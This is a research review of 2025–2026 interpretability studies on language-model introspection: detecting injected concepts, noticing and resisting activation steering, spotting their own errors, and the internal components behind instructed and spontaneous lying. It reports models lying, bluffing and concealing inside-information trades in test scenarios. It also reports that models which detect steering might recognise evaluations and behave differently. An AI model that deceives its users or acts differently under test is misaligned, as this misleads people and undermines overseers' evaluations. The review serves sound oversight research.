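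| Model | Named the altered position | Answered "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labeling the words. They overstate how well the models handle a typical concept, because the researchers used only concepts from the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials.

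Zou and colleagues then searched the middle layers for sets of 32 attention heads, which they call gate heads, that together affect whether the model reports a change. Replacing the gate heads' outputs in an injected run with their outputs from a normal run raised the share of "none" answers from 24–38 percent to 61–82 percent, depending on the model. When the researchers instead put outputs from an injected run into a normal run, the share of answers naming a position rose from 11–37 percent to 42–69 percent. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect. The researchers chose the sets separately for the two experiments, and about half the heads appeared in both.

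These gates permit a report when they carry the injected signal, whereas Macar and colleagues' gates, the "No" features, block a report when active.

One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position the model names. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different word on the list, Qwen and Llama usually named that word's position. The effect was weaker in Gemma.

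To separate the two roles, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. They put both into a run with no injection:

| Model | Named the router heads' position | Named the gate heads' position | Named another position | Answered "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 2.9% | 9% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 3.2% | 33% | 26% |
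| Gemma 3 12B | 40.1% | 4.9% | 16% | 39% |

The answer follows the router heads far more often than the gate heads. When the model named any position, it chose the router heads' position about 76 percent of the time in Qwen, 66 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama.

### Do the gate heads control the router heads?

Zou and colleagues describe a gating mechanism, since injected router outputs do not fully restore reports when the gate heads have their normal outputs. If the gate heads let the router heads' signal through, the two groups should have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The published figures allow a four-run test of this. The table shows how often the model named a position in a run with no injection, depending on which heads received outputs from an injected run:

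| Model | Both | Gate heads only | Router heads only | Neither | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.3 | 36.2 | 14.1 | 10.6 | +10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 | 67.7 | 42.7 | 37.2 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.7 | 42.7 | 9.8 | 12.2 | +21.4 |

The interaction is clearly positive in Gemma, moderately positive in Qwen, and close to zero in Llama, where the two groups seem to add to the reporting rate independently. Small differences mean little, because the figures are percentages, not logits, and the "neither" figures come from only 180 prompts.

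The same data show how much of the gate heads' effect passes through the router heads. In Gemma, the gate heads' injected outputs raised the reporting rate by 50 points when the router heads were free to respond, and by 31 points when the researchers held the router heads at their normal outputs. Holding the router heads fixed reduced the increase from 31 to 26 points in Qwen and hardly changed it in Llama. The gate heads therefore partly control the router heads in Gemma, but in all three models most of their effect on whether the model reports a change does not pass through the router heads.

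### Why one study finds MLPs and the other attention heads

The two studies inject at different positions, which gives their models different tasks. Macar and colleagues follow Lindsey's procedure, in which the injection also covers the position where the answer begins. The injected information is already present there, so the MLPs at that position can process it without attention. Zou and colleagues inject at a single word earlier in the prompt. Only attention can carry information from that word to the answer, so some attention heads must be involved.

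The two studies also used different methods. Zou and colleagues searched only for attention heads and left MLPs for future work. Macar and colleagues tested both attention and MLPs, but they replaced attention layers one at a time and looked for individual heads that helped predict detection. If several heads in different layers carry the same signal, those tests could miss them, while a search for 32 heads at once could find them. Macar and colleagues say that attention layers contribute collectively. The two results are therefore compatible, and the same model could use attention to collect evidence of a disturbance and MLPs to turn that evidence into a "yes" or "no".

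### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can detect an injected concept without identifying it. The models often reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept, typically something common and concrete like "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. Consistent with this, Macar and colleagues found that detection and identification depend on largely different layers.

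Lederman and Mahowald also considered an explanation they call probability matching. Adding "bread" to a model's activations may lead it to predict text about bread and assign a low probability to the actual prompt. The model could then report that something is wrong because of this mismatch, without inspecting its own state. Macar and colleagues summarize the evidence as suggesting that this explains some of the behavior but not all of it.

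The ten-position task limits this explanation, because the injection directly affects only one word and the model must identify which. But the task does not exclude it, because Zou and colleagues found that the router heads attend to the token immediately after the altered word, which is where a mismatch between the altered state and the following text would first appear.

### Unusual text and unusual activations

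Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a broader objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's experiment, anything unusual happens only in the injection trials, so a model that detects unusual situations in general would give the same answers as one that detects changes to its activations.

To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false positives on ordinary trials, but they also often reported an injected thought on gaslight trials. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and neither, they could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart. Llama mostly chose manipulated activations, and Qwen mostly chose neither.

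Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found their circuit, also failed this three-way test. Some of the evidence carriers are topic-specific, so text about their topics might also activate them. Measuring the "No" gates on gaslight trials would show whether an obsessive prompt and an injection suppress the same features.

The gaslight result is also ambiguous. A prompt about an obsession changes the model's internal state, so a model that reports an odd preoccupation may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. They conclude that the original experiment cannot show that reports specifically track interventions on activations.

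Zou and colleagues report two controls for general anomaly detection. In the first, they replaced one of the listed words with the concept word or a random word and injected nothing. The models named that position in only 1 to 11 percent of trials, so an out-of-place word is not enough. But an out-of-place word is a much milder anomaly than telling a model that it is obsessed with something, so this control doesn't fully answer the gaslight result.

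In the second control, Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors. Qwen and Gemma named the right position in less than 1 percent of trials and Llama in 7 percent, and the models reported changes about as often as when nothing was injected. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what is injected, not just to being disturbed. But they compared unselected random directions with concepts chosen because the models could locate them, which exaggerates the difference.

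The results of Rubin and colleagues suggest the opposite. Half of their injections used random directions. OLMo located 89.6 percent of all injections, so it must have located at least 79 percent of the random ones, even if it located every concept. Their task may be easier, because they altered whole sentences and did not offer "none" as an answer. A model might detect a random disturbance well enough to identify its position when it has to choose one, but not well enough to report a change when it could say "none".

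### What would count as self-monitoring?

Singh and colleagues reserve introspection in the strong sense for second-order processes, which represent something about the model's own processing. A model could distinguish altered activations from unusual text without meeting this standard. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule might be accurate and respond directly to the internal state, but it would only be a simple detector that triggers a fixed sentence.

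Zou and colleagues set a lower bar. For them, detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on that change, the influence is internal and the model does not simply translate the change into an answer. The definition of a monitor used for components is weaker still, and the threshold rule would meet it. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but Singh and colleagues suggest several ways to test the stronger claim:

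- A signal that supposedly means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
- The model should use the signal for other purposes, such as hedging an answer.
- The signal should follow the abnormality and not a cue that usually accompanies it. If an unusually large activation is the cue, researchers could test large activations without an injection and injections that leave the size unchanged.

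The "No" gates respond to many different concepts, which partly meets the first test. The experiments so far mostly measure how a model answers a direct question about injections, so they provide less evidence about the second test.

Singh and colleagues also show that the tasks in some other experiments do not require access to internal states. In one, a model sees sentences labeled according to its own activations and predicts the labels of new ones. Simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did as well as the model. Concept injection avoids this problem because it changes the activations without changing the text.

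### Noticing steering without resisting it

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to detect concept vectors injected into their activations. The best model detected 95.5 percent of injections of concepts that were not in its training data, named 71.2 percent of them correctly, and made no false reports. The detection mechanism was spread across the network's layers, which gradually rotated different injected vectors toward a shared "detection" direction. These results show that models can learn to detect injections, but not that they do so by default.

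The trained models were also easier to steer than the originals on both factual and safety tests. They could report that someone was influencing them and still follow the influence. Detecting steering is therefore not the same as controlling its effects, although a model might recover from steering by some other means as it writes.

To report on a state, a model must also be able to put it into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues addressed this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Zou and colleagues cite as describing which internal representations a model can express.

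These abilities complicate safety evaluations. Evaluators sometimes add steering vectors to see how a model would behave in a different internal state, and they usually assume the model cannot detect the change. If it does detect the change, it might recognize the test and behave differently. Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring the gate heads for signs that a model has detected an edit. Evaluators would first need to check how often the same heads respond to unusual prompts.

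## 2026: whether models detect and correct their own errors

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering, but the models could report it and still follow it. Other models sometimes stop partway through a steered reply, say they have made a mistake and start again. These recoveries raise two separate questions: whether the model has an internal signal that something has gone wrong, and whether that signal changes what the model does next. Such a signal may have no effect, and a model may correct itself only because the mistake is visible in the text it has already written.

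### Recovery from steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, use the term "endogenous steering resistance" for a model's recovery from irrelevant steering while the steering continues. They gave five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models 38 requests, such as "Explain how to calculate probability." At every token of the reply, they added the direction of an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature to the model's activations. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each reply into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored the attempts. The steering was strong enough to lower the average score of first attempts to about 30 out of 100.

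In one example, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B toward body positions, and it began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, raising its score from 0 to 75. When steered, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4 percent of replies, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8 percent of all replies. The four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1 percent of replies. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 replies. The measure counts only announced restarts, so it would miss silent compensation like that seen after some ablations.

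To find features involved in recovery, the team shuffled Llama's unsteered replies so that each one followed the wrong request. They then searched for features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs, which gave them 26. Setting these to zero during steering made recovery less common:

| Features set to zero | Replies that started over | Replies that started over and improved |
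|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected features | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features with similar activity | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The comparison with random features makes it unlikely that general disruption explains the drop in recoveries. The selected features do contribute to recovery, but almost three-quarters of recoveries still happen without them. In a check on 20 new requests, the recovery rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, but this adds little evidence because the counts were only 12 and 9 replies out of about 240 in each condition.

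### Detecting a disturbance or reading the text

McKenzie and colleagues first called these features "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after feedback from reviewers. One reason is that the features' automatically generated labels are unreliable. Another is that only about half of the features were clearly more active on off-topic text. Some were more active on on-topic text, and ablating only those reduced recovery on the new requests about as much as ablating the others did. That shouldn't happen if the features worked by detecting off-topic text, although these counts are also very small.

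The 26 features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part of a recovered reply as in replies that stayed on topic throughout. But the two kinds of reply also contain different words, so the features may be responding to the text rather than to the disturbed activations.

In one control, off-topic text alone was enough to trigger a restart. The researchers copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies into new runs and let the model continue without steering. It started over in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of these runs, depending on the length of the copied text, compared with 2 to 3 percent when it was steered on the same requests. About 95 percent of the unsteered restarts improved the reply, compared with about 50 percent of the steered ones. The 2 to 3 percent restart rate is lower than the overall rate of 7.4 percent because the comparison leaves out requests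 on which the model corrected itself early. Even so, no internal monitor is needed to explain the restarts, and steering seems to make successful correction harder.

It is less clear how the model stays on topic after restarting, since the steering continues. For 447 recoveries, the team compared three kinds of steered text and scored each for relevance:

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
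| Steered reply from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own steered text after its correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about 22 of the 46 points of improvement. The rest might come from an internal mechanism that resists the steering, or from a phrase like "that's not right" keeping a model on topic better than an ordinary passage does. The researchers chose these 447 cases because the restart had improved the reply, which may exaggerate the difference.

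Researchers could test whether the 26 features monitor the disturbance itself by giving the model the same off-topic text with and without steering and comparing the features' activity.

Resistance to steering could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also weaken steering that developers add for safety. A simple instruction can increase this resistance. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, its recovery rate rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent.

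### A confidence signal next to the answer

Steering produces artificial errors, so two studies from Google DeepMind are useful because they examined ordinary wrong answers, mainly to trivia questions. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the confidence that Gemma 3 27B states after answering. They found that the confidence information collects at the line break immediately after the answer, before the model reaches the request for a confidence rating.

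Their best evidence comes from swapping activations at the line break. When they inserted the activation from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence one, the model stated lower confidence, even though the question and answer in the text were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had smaller effects, so the line break seems to carry information about confidence and not only about the particular answer. This information goes beyond the probabilities the model gave the answer's tokens. This mechanism therefore differs from entropy neurons, which adjust the next-token probabilities themselves.

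*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same signal helps a model find and fix its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions. In a new prompt, it was given each question with its own answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and then answered again. It accepted 98 percent of its correct answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answer to 79.2 percent on the second.

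The researchers measured error detection with

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. On a sample of 1,000 questions, d′ was 1.17. It fell to 0.09 when the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which hid the answer from the model. They then restored the normal activation at one position and one layer at a time:

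| Position restored | Best layer | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the activation at the line break alone recovered about 74 percent of the model's lost ability to detect errors. Restoring the activation at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could predict the model's judgment from that token too.

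However, the line break is not necessary, since replacing its activation with an average hardly changed d′ at any layer. At layer 27, replacing the last answer token's activation in the same way lowered d′ from about 1.20 to 0.82, and replacing both lowered it to 0.31. In the four-run test, these values give an interaction of about −0.5, as expected if each position can compensate for the loss of the other.

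In these experiments, the researchers restored the line break's activation from the same question, so they might have restored information about the answer rather than a judgment of it. The earlier swaps are evidence against this for stated confidence, but the error-detection experiments did not include a similar swap.

The signal also doesn't seem to depend on how the model produced the answer. When Gemma judged wrong answers that another model had written, it accepted 31 percent of the plausible ones and 2 percent of the unrelated ones. It may therefore be checking whether the written answer fits the question. Such a check is a form of error detection, but it does not require one component to monitor the components that generated the answer.

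### Predicting which errors the model can fix

Gemma changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong answers, and about a third of the changes produced a correct one. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which changes would succeed. They compared a probe at the line break with a baseline that combined observable measures, such as stated confidence and how strongly the model judged its answer to be right or wrong. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

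| Wrong answers that the model changed | Observable measures | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own trivia answers | 0.475 | 0.614 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B's own trivia answers | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| Trivia answers from another model, shown to Gemma | 0.64–0.71 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Gemma's own answers about how two sentences relate | 0.512 | 0.862 |

The probe outperforms the observable measures in every case, but on Gemma's own trivia answers it is only moderately better than chance. It scores higher on another model's answers, perhaps partly because that task is easier. Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly, so the probe could do well by detecting whether Gemma knew the fact.

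The probe also seems specific to its task. A probe trained on corrections to trivia answers performed close to chance on the sentence task, and vice versa. This is evidence against a general signal that an error is fixable. The interventions tested only the model's judgment of its first answer, so the evidence linking the signal to successful correction is still correlational.

### Confidence during step-by-step reasoning

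*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) found much less evidence of self-monitoring while models were still working on a problem. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved math problems step by step. After each step, they output percentages for their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to locate the first mistake in 2,017 solutions.

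At the first mistake, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was still 95.1 to 99.9 percent. Confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes, compared with 4.1 percent of correct steps at the same depth. In the other three models, it fell that much at no more than 1.6 percent of mistakes. When Theron compared steps at the same position, stated confidence had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.56 for distinguishing sound solutions from ones that had already gone wrong.

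Theron then cut solutions off just after the first mistake, set both confidence figures to either 95 or 10 percent, and let the model continue. The same change after correct steps shows the cost of a false alarm:

| Model | Correct final answer after a mistake: 95% → 10% confidence | Correct final answer after a correct step: 95% → 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
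| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

All four models corrected more mistakes when the text expressed doubt, but they also abandoned some correct reasoning. Theron repeated the test with an added instruction to re-examine earlier steps if confidence fell below 50 percent. When the stated confidence was 10 percent, Llama showed signs of reconsidering in 92.3 percent of continuations after a mistake and 91.7 percent after a correct step. For Phi-4, the rate was 83.5 percent in both cases. When the stated confidence was 95 percent, Llama reconsidered in 49.1 percent of continuations after a mistake and Phi-4 in 17.0 percent, compared with at most 4.5 percent after correct steps. A mistake therefore does seem to make these two models more likely to reconsider, but at a stated confidence of 10 percent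 they reconsidered about equally often with or without one.

An outside monitor could supply the doubt, but it would have to be accurate enough to do more good than harm. Theron calculates the minimum share of its alarms that must be correct as

harm to correct solutions ÷ (gain on mistaken solutions + harm to correct solutions)

For Llama without the added instruction, the threshold is 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0), or 56 percent. Thresholds range from 36 percent for Qwen to 67 percent for Mistral.

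### Models, tasks or measures?

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B. It rejected about half of its own wrong trivia answers, but its stated confidence fell noticeably at only 1.6 percent of its math mistakes. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the trivia and math results disagree.

The tasks differ in ways that probably matter. In the trivia experiment, the model judges a finished answer in a new prompt, whereas in the math experiment it rates a step it has just written and is about to build on. Trivia questions also vary widely in difficulty, so stated confidence can predict errors just by being lower for obscure questions. Theron's results benefit less from this because they include only problems that the model sometimes solves.

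Theron judged self-monitoring only by the percentages that the models wrote, so the models might have had an internal signal that those percentages did not express. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such a signal in math solutions. Probes on the models' activations predicted whether a completed solution was wrong with an AUC of 0.74 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B, both of which Theron also tested. But average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

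However, such a probe may rely partly on clues in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A probe predicted whether the answer was wrong with an AUC of 0.81, but a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. No single probe was better than a rule based only on the solution's length at locating the step where a solution became unrecoverable. An internal signal may therefore show that a solution is likely to fail but not where it went wrong, and Theron's test required the latter.

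Even a reliable internal signal of an error may not affect the model's answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the earlier steps of a problem. Probes detected the errors almost perfectly in all five model variants, but were close to chance at predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong. Because the errors were in the text, the probes may have picked up the faulty text itself rather than any response to it by the model.

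Yuan and colleagues tried to use their signal to improve answers, with little success. Subtracting the error direction while the model wrote changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. When they used the probe to choose the best of 12 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 62 percent, compared with 75 percent for a majority vote. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. The claim that it is not causal is too strong. Their main causal test inserted activations from correct solutions into wrong ones, which made the output incoherent. Because this disrupted the whole computation, the test can't show whether the model normally uses the signal.

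Models trained to reason at length show more evidence of an internal signal that affects correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of four such models. On grade-school math problems, Qwen3-4B corrected its written reasoning in 42.7 percent of cases. The three DeepSeek-R1 models rarely did so, but in 55 to 78 percent of cases they gave the correct final answer even though their written reasoning had reached a wrong one.

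The researchers then computed a "critique vector", the difference between the average activations during these silent recoveries and during ordinary correct answers. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after inserted mistakes from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent, so the vector affects whether the model recovers.

Recovery was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. On the original versions of the same problems, 5 to 11 percent of the chains of reasoning that reached a wrong result still led to a correct final answer, depending on the model. Inserted mistakes are probably easier to overcome, because the model can often solve the problem without help and may never have made that mistake itself. High recovery rates after inserted mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a model can catch its own mistakes.

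Theron proposes a control that would help separate the effects of task and measure. Researchers would cut a solution off at its first mistake, remove the confidence figures, and ask the same model in a new prompt whether the solution so far is correct. If the model could find the mistake there, it would be able to recognize the error but fail to do so while still writing the solution. A probe at the same step of the original run would show whether information about the mistake was already present when the model wrote that it was 95 percent sure.

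## 2025 to 2026: internal control in deception and its use for oversight

In deception, a model's false answer serves a purpose, such as following an instruction to lie or winning a game. A model may also answer wrongly because it failed to use what it knew, even when its activations contain the right answer. Since 2025, several teams have searched for components that produce deceptive answers. If these components exist, overseers might be able to monitor them for signs of deception or switch them off. But a component can look like part of a deception mechanism when it only represents an instruction or the content of the next sentence.

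### Heads that carry out an instruction to lie

The simplest way to study lying is to instruct a model to lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" They then used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream, on the middle and late layers at the template tokens between the question and the reply. Candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared at these tokens before the model began its reply.

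The researchers then disabled components and measured how well the model could still lie. MLPs at the template tokens mattered most in roughly the first 15 layers. The template tokens attended to the subject of the question around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The result reached the last token before the reply around layer 13. Blocking any of these steps disrupted the lie.

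Next, the researchers searched for the attention heads whose removal most reduced lying. They used questions that the model normally answers correctly but almost always lies about when told to. Setting 12 of its 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to the level of the model's ordinary factual errors. In a longer example, the intact model was told to invent an answer and described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads removed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

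These heads are controllers that allow the lie when active. But they may not be specific to lying. Because the prompts tell the model to lie, the heads might carry many kinds of instructions. Huan and colleagues found that the template tokens did not play the same role when the model told the truth, but a truthful answer doesn't require the model to change its usual reply. A better comparison would be an unrelated instruction, such as answering in French. If removing the same 12 heads also stopped the model from following that instruction, the heads would not be specific to lying.

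Steering provides some evidence beyond that from direct instructions. When the model had been told to lie, adding an honesty direction in layers 10 to 15 raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 percent. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 61.3 to 59.7 percent. In simulated sales conversations, steering also gave a better trade-off between honesty and sales than changing the salesperson's prompt.

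*Representations in Motion* (2026) also found that the heads with the largest individual effects on lying were concentrated in a few layers. It also analyzed role-plays that give the model a reason to lie without instructing it to lie. Such lies can be hard to elicit, and in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), prompts that offered only an incentive produced relatively few outright fabrications.

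### Deception without an instruction

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied four reasoning models in five situations where misleading someone is useful. They never told the models to deceive. A program labeled each outcome by comparing the model's action with the full state of the game or scenario:

| Situation | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | Announcing a rank that doesn't match the cards played |
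| Maze guide, paid per instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment adviser | Recommending the worst product because it pays the highest commission |
| Car sales | Concealing or playing down a known defect |
| Job negotiation | Claiming a better competing offer than the real one |

To find where deception becomes likely, the researchers cut off a model's reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They called a sentence a commitment point if adding it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. Between 16 and 58 percent of deceptive reasoning traces contained one, depending on the model. The experiments on attention heads therefore don't cover cases in which deception becomes likely only gradually.

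Those experiments had four steps:

1. Keep the reasoning before the commitment sentence, and pair the deceptive sentence with an honest one that the model wrote from the same point.
2. Estimate how much each head's activation affects the deceptive sentence, by approximating the effect of replacing it with the activation from the honest one.
3. On Bluff, choose the smallest set of top-ranked heads whose replacement at least halves the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens.
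4. Test the same heads, without reselecting them, on new Bluff examples and in the other situations.

The selected sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3 percent of each model's total.

| Intervention | Fall in average token probability |
|---|---|
| Selected heads, new Bluff examples | 45.5–75.4% |
| Selected heads, other situations | 30.7–77.3% |
| Random heads, including ones from the same layers | Usually below 15%, up to about 27% |

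The most important result is that heads chosen on a card game also affected sales talk and investment advice. But the honest and deceptive sentences contain different words, so the replaced activations might carry the content of the honest sentence rather than a decision to be honest.

Merrill and Srivastava partly tested this by inserting activations from unrelated deceptive sentences, which had less effect than activations from honest sentences. However, the two sets differed in more than honesty, because the honest activations also came from the same point in the same reasoning. A closer control would use another deceptive sentence written from that point.

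The effect is also hard to interpret because the measure doesn't capture how often the model would deceive. In a 15-token sentence, halving the average token probability makes the whole sentence about 33,000 times less likely. A 15 percent fall, which random heads can produce, still makes it about 11 times less likely.

In a steering experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers started from points where deception was already likely and pushed the selected attention heads toward honesty for the first 50 tokens. Deception fell in every situation, from 63.0 to 51.9 percent on average. They consider this reduction a lower bound, because the model could return to a deceptive plan once the steering stopped.

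### When a false statement is not evidence of deception

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that deceptive-looking output doesn't establish a deceptive mechanism. The paper gives the example of a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system will trade and deny it a quarter of the time, although nothing in it favors misleading anyone. The paper describes four ways to confuse deceptive-looking output with a deceptive mechanism and tests them on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

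A model's report of a hidden choice is not necessarily evidence that it made that choice earlier. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model's internal state was also identical and could not contain a different choice each time. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across the options, but this variation was not a lie about an earlier decision. When the prompt itself stated a secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability.

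Random sampling can also produce a false answer to which the model assigns a lower probability than the true one. Shkolnikov gave the models factual records and compared the probabilities of the true and false answers before sampling one. The sampling settings usually excluded the false answer. When they didn't, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the model could assign a higher probability to the true answer.

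Even a preference for the false answer might be an ordinary mistake. To test whether the preference depends on misleading someone, Shkolnikov used a scenario in which a trading agent acts on an inside tip and reports to a manager. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know about it. This is good evidence that the recipient's knowledge affects the answer, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the question is worded. With negatively worded questions, the difference was only 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen.

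A deceptive strategy can come from the prompt rather than the model. Explicitly telling the agent to conceal the tip raised its preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving it only an objective and a reason to conceal. When the prompt doesn't supply the strategy, the model may have learned it from training data, but Shkolnikov's experiments don't establish where it came from.

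These distinctions affect how to interpret the results on attention heads. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that a navigation error in the maze counts as deception. A commitment sentence may also create the commitment rather than reveal it, because the model reads that sentence when it writes the next one. Readers could often see the change in the text. A majority predicted deception for 26.1 percent of excerpts that stopped just before the commitment sentence and for 78.7 percent of those that included it.

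Researchers could apply the manager test to the model's internals. In Bluff, they could change only whether the opponent can see the cards. If the selected heads help produce deception specifically, their activity or effect should change when the opponent can see the cards and can no longer be fooled.

### Features labeled "deception"

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) changed what Llama 3.3 70B reports about itself by adjusting sparse-autoencoder features whose labels mention deception. They told the model to stay focused on its own act of focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. In each trial they suppressed or amplified two to four features related to deception or role-play.

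When Berg and colleagues suppressed the model's role-play features, it said it was conscious in 96 percent of trials, compared with 16 percent when they amplified them. The features therefore inhibit the claim when active. If the claims were role-play, amplifying these features would be expected to make them more common. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies having experiences, but they do not conclude that it is conscious.

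Suppressing the features may instead weaken a trained habit of denial. This would resemble the Gemma experiments, in which removing the refusal direction made reports of injected thoughts more common. Berg and colleagues doubt this explanation because the same changes produced no claims of experience after three other kinds of prompt and had little effect on how the model handled violent, sexual or other restricted content.

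The team also tested the features on TruthfulQA. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, which fits the idea that the features affect honesty. But this compares two interventions with each other, so it doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less truthful.

A more basic problem is that automatic labels can be wrong, as in the work on recovery from steering. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested deception-labeled features in the same model, during a game in which players lie about which faction they belong to. Turning the features down or up did not stop the model from lying. One of them, labeled as tactical deception and misdirection methods, shares its label with a feature that Berg and colleagues used. By contrast, adjusting a feature labeled as concerning bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.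 The deception features may be mislabeled, or strategic lying may depend on other components.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) selects features by their effects rather than their labels. It keeps a feature if strongly changing it makes a model reveal a secret key it had been hiding, or hide one it had been revealing. But this test could also select features involved in secrecy or in following instructions, not just deception.

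### What an overseer would need

An overseer can use a component as an alarm for deception if its activity accurately indicates when the model is deceiving. Preventing deception by changing the component also requires evidence that the component affects whether the model deceives. Both uses require the result to hold on new kinds of input and after further training.

Classifiers that use a model's internal activity are currently only moderately accurate in unfamiliar situations. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to predict commitment points in four of their situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only words had AUCs of at most 0.54, close to chance, while those that combined attention patterns with activations had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.76. Sparse-autoencoder features may not improve accuracy, since *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain from them over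 ordinary activations when detecting deception in Gemma 2 27B.

### A trigger that missed every case

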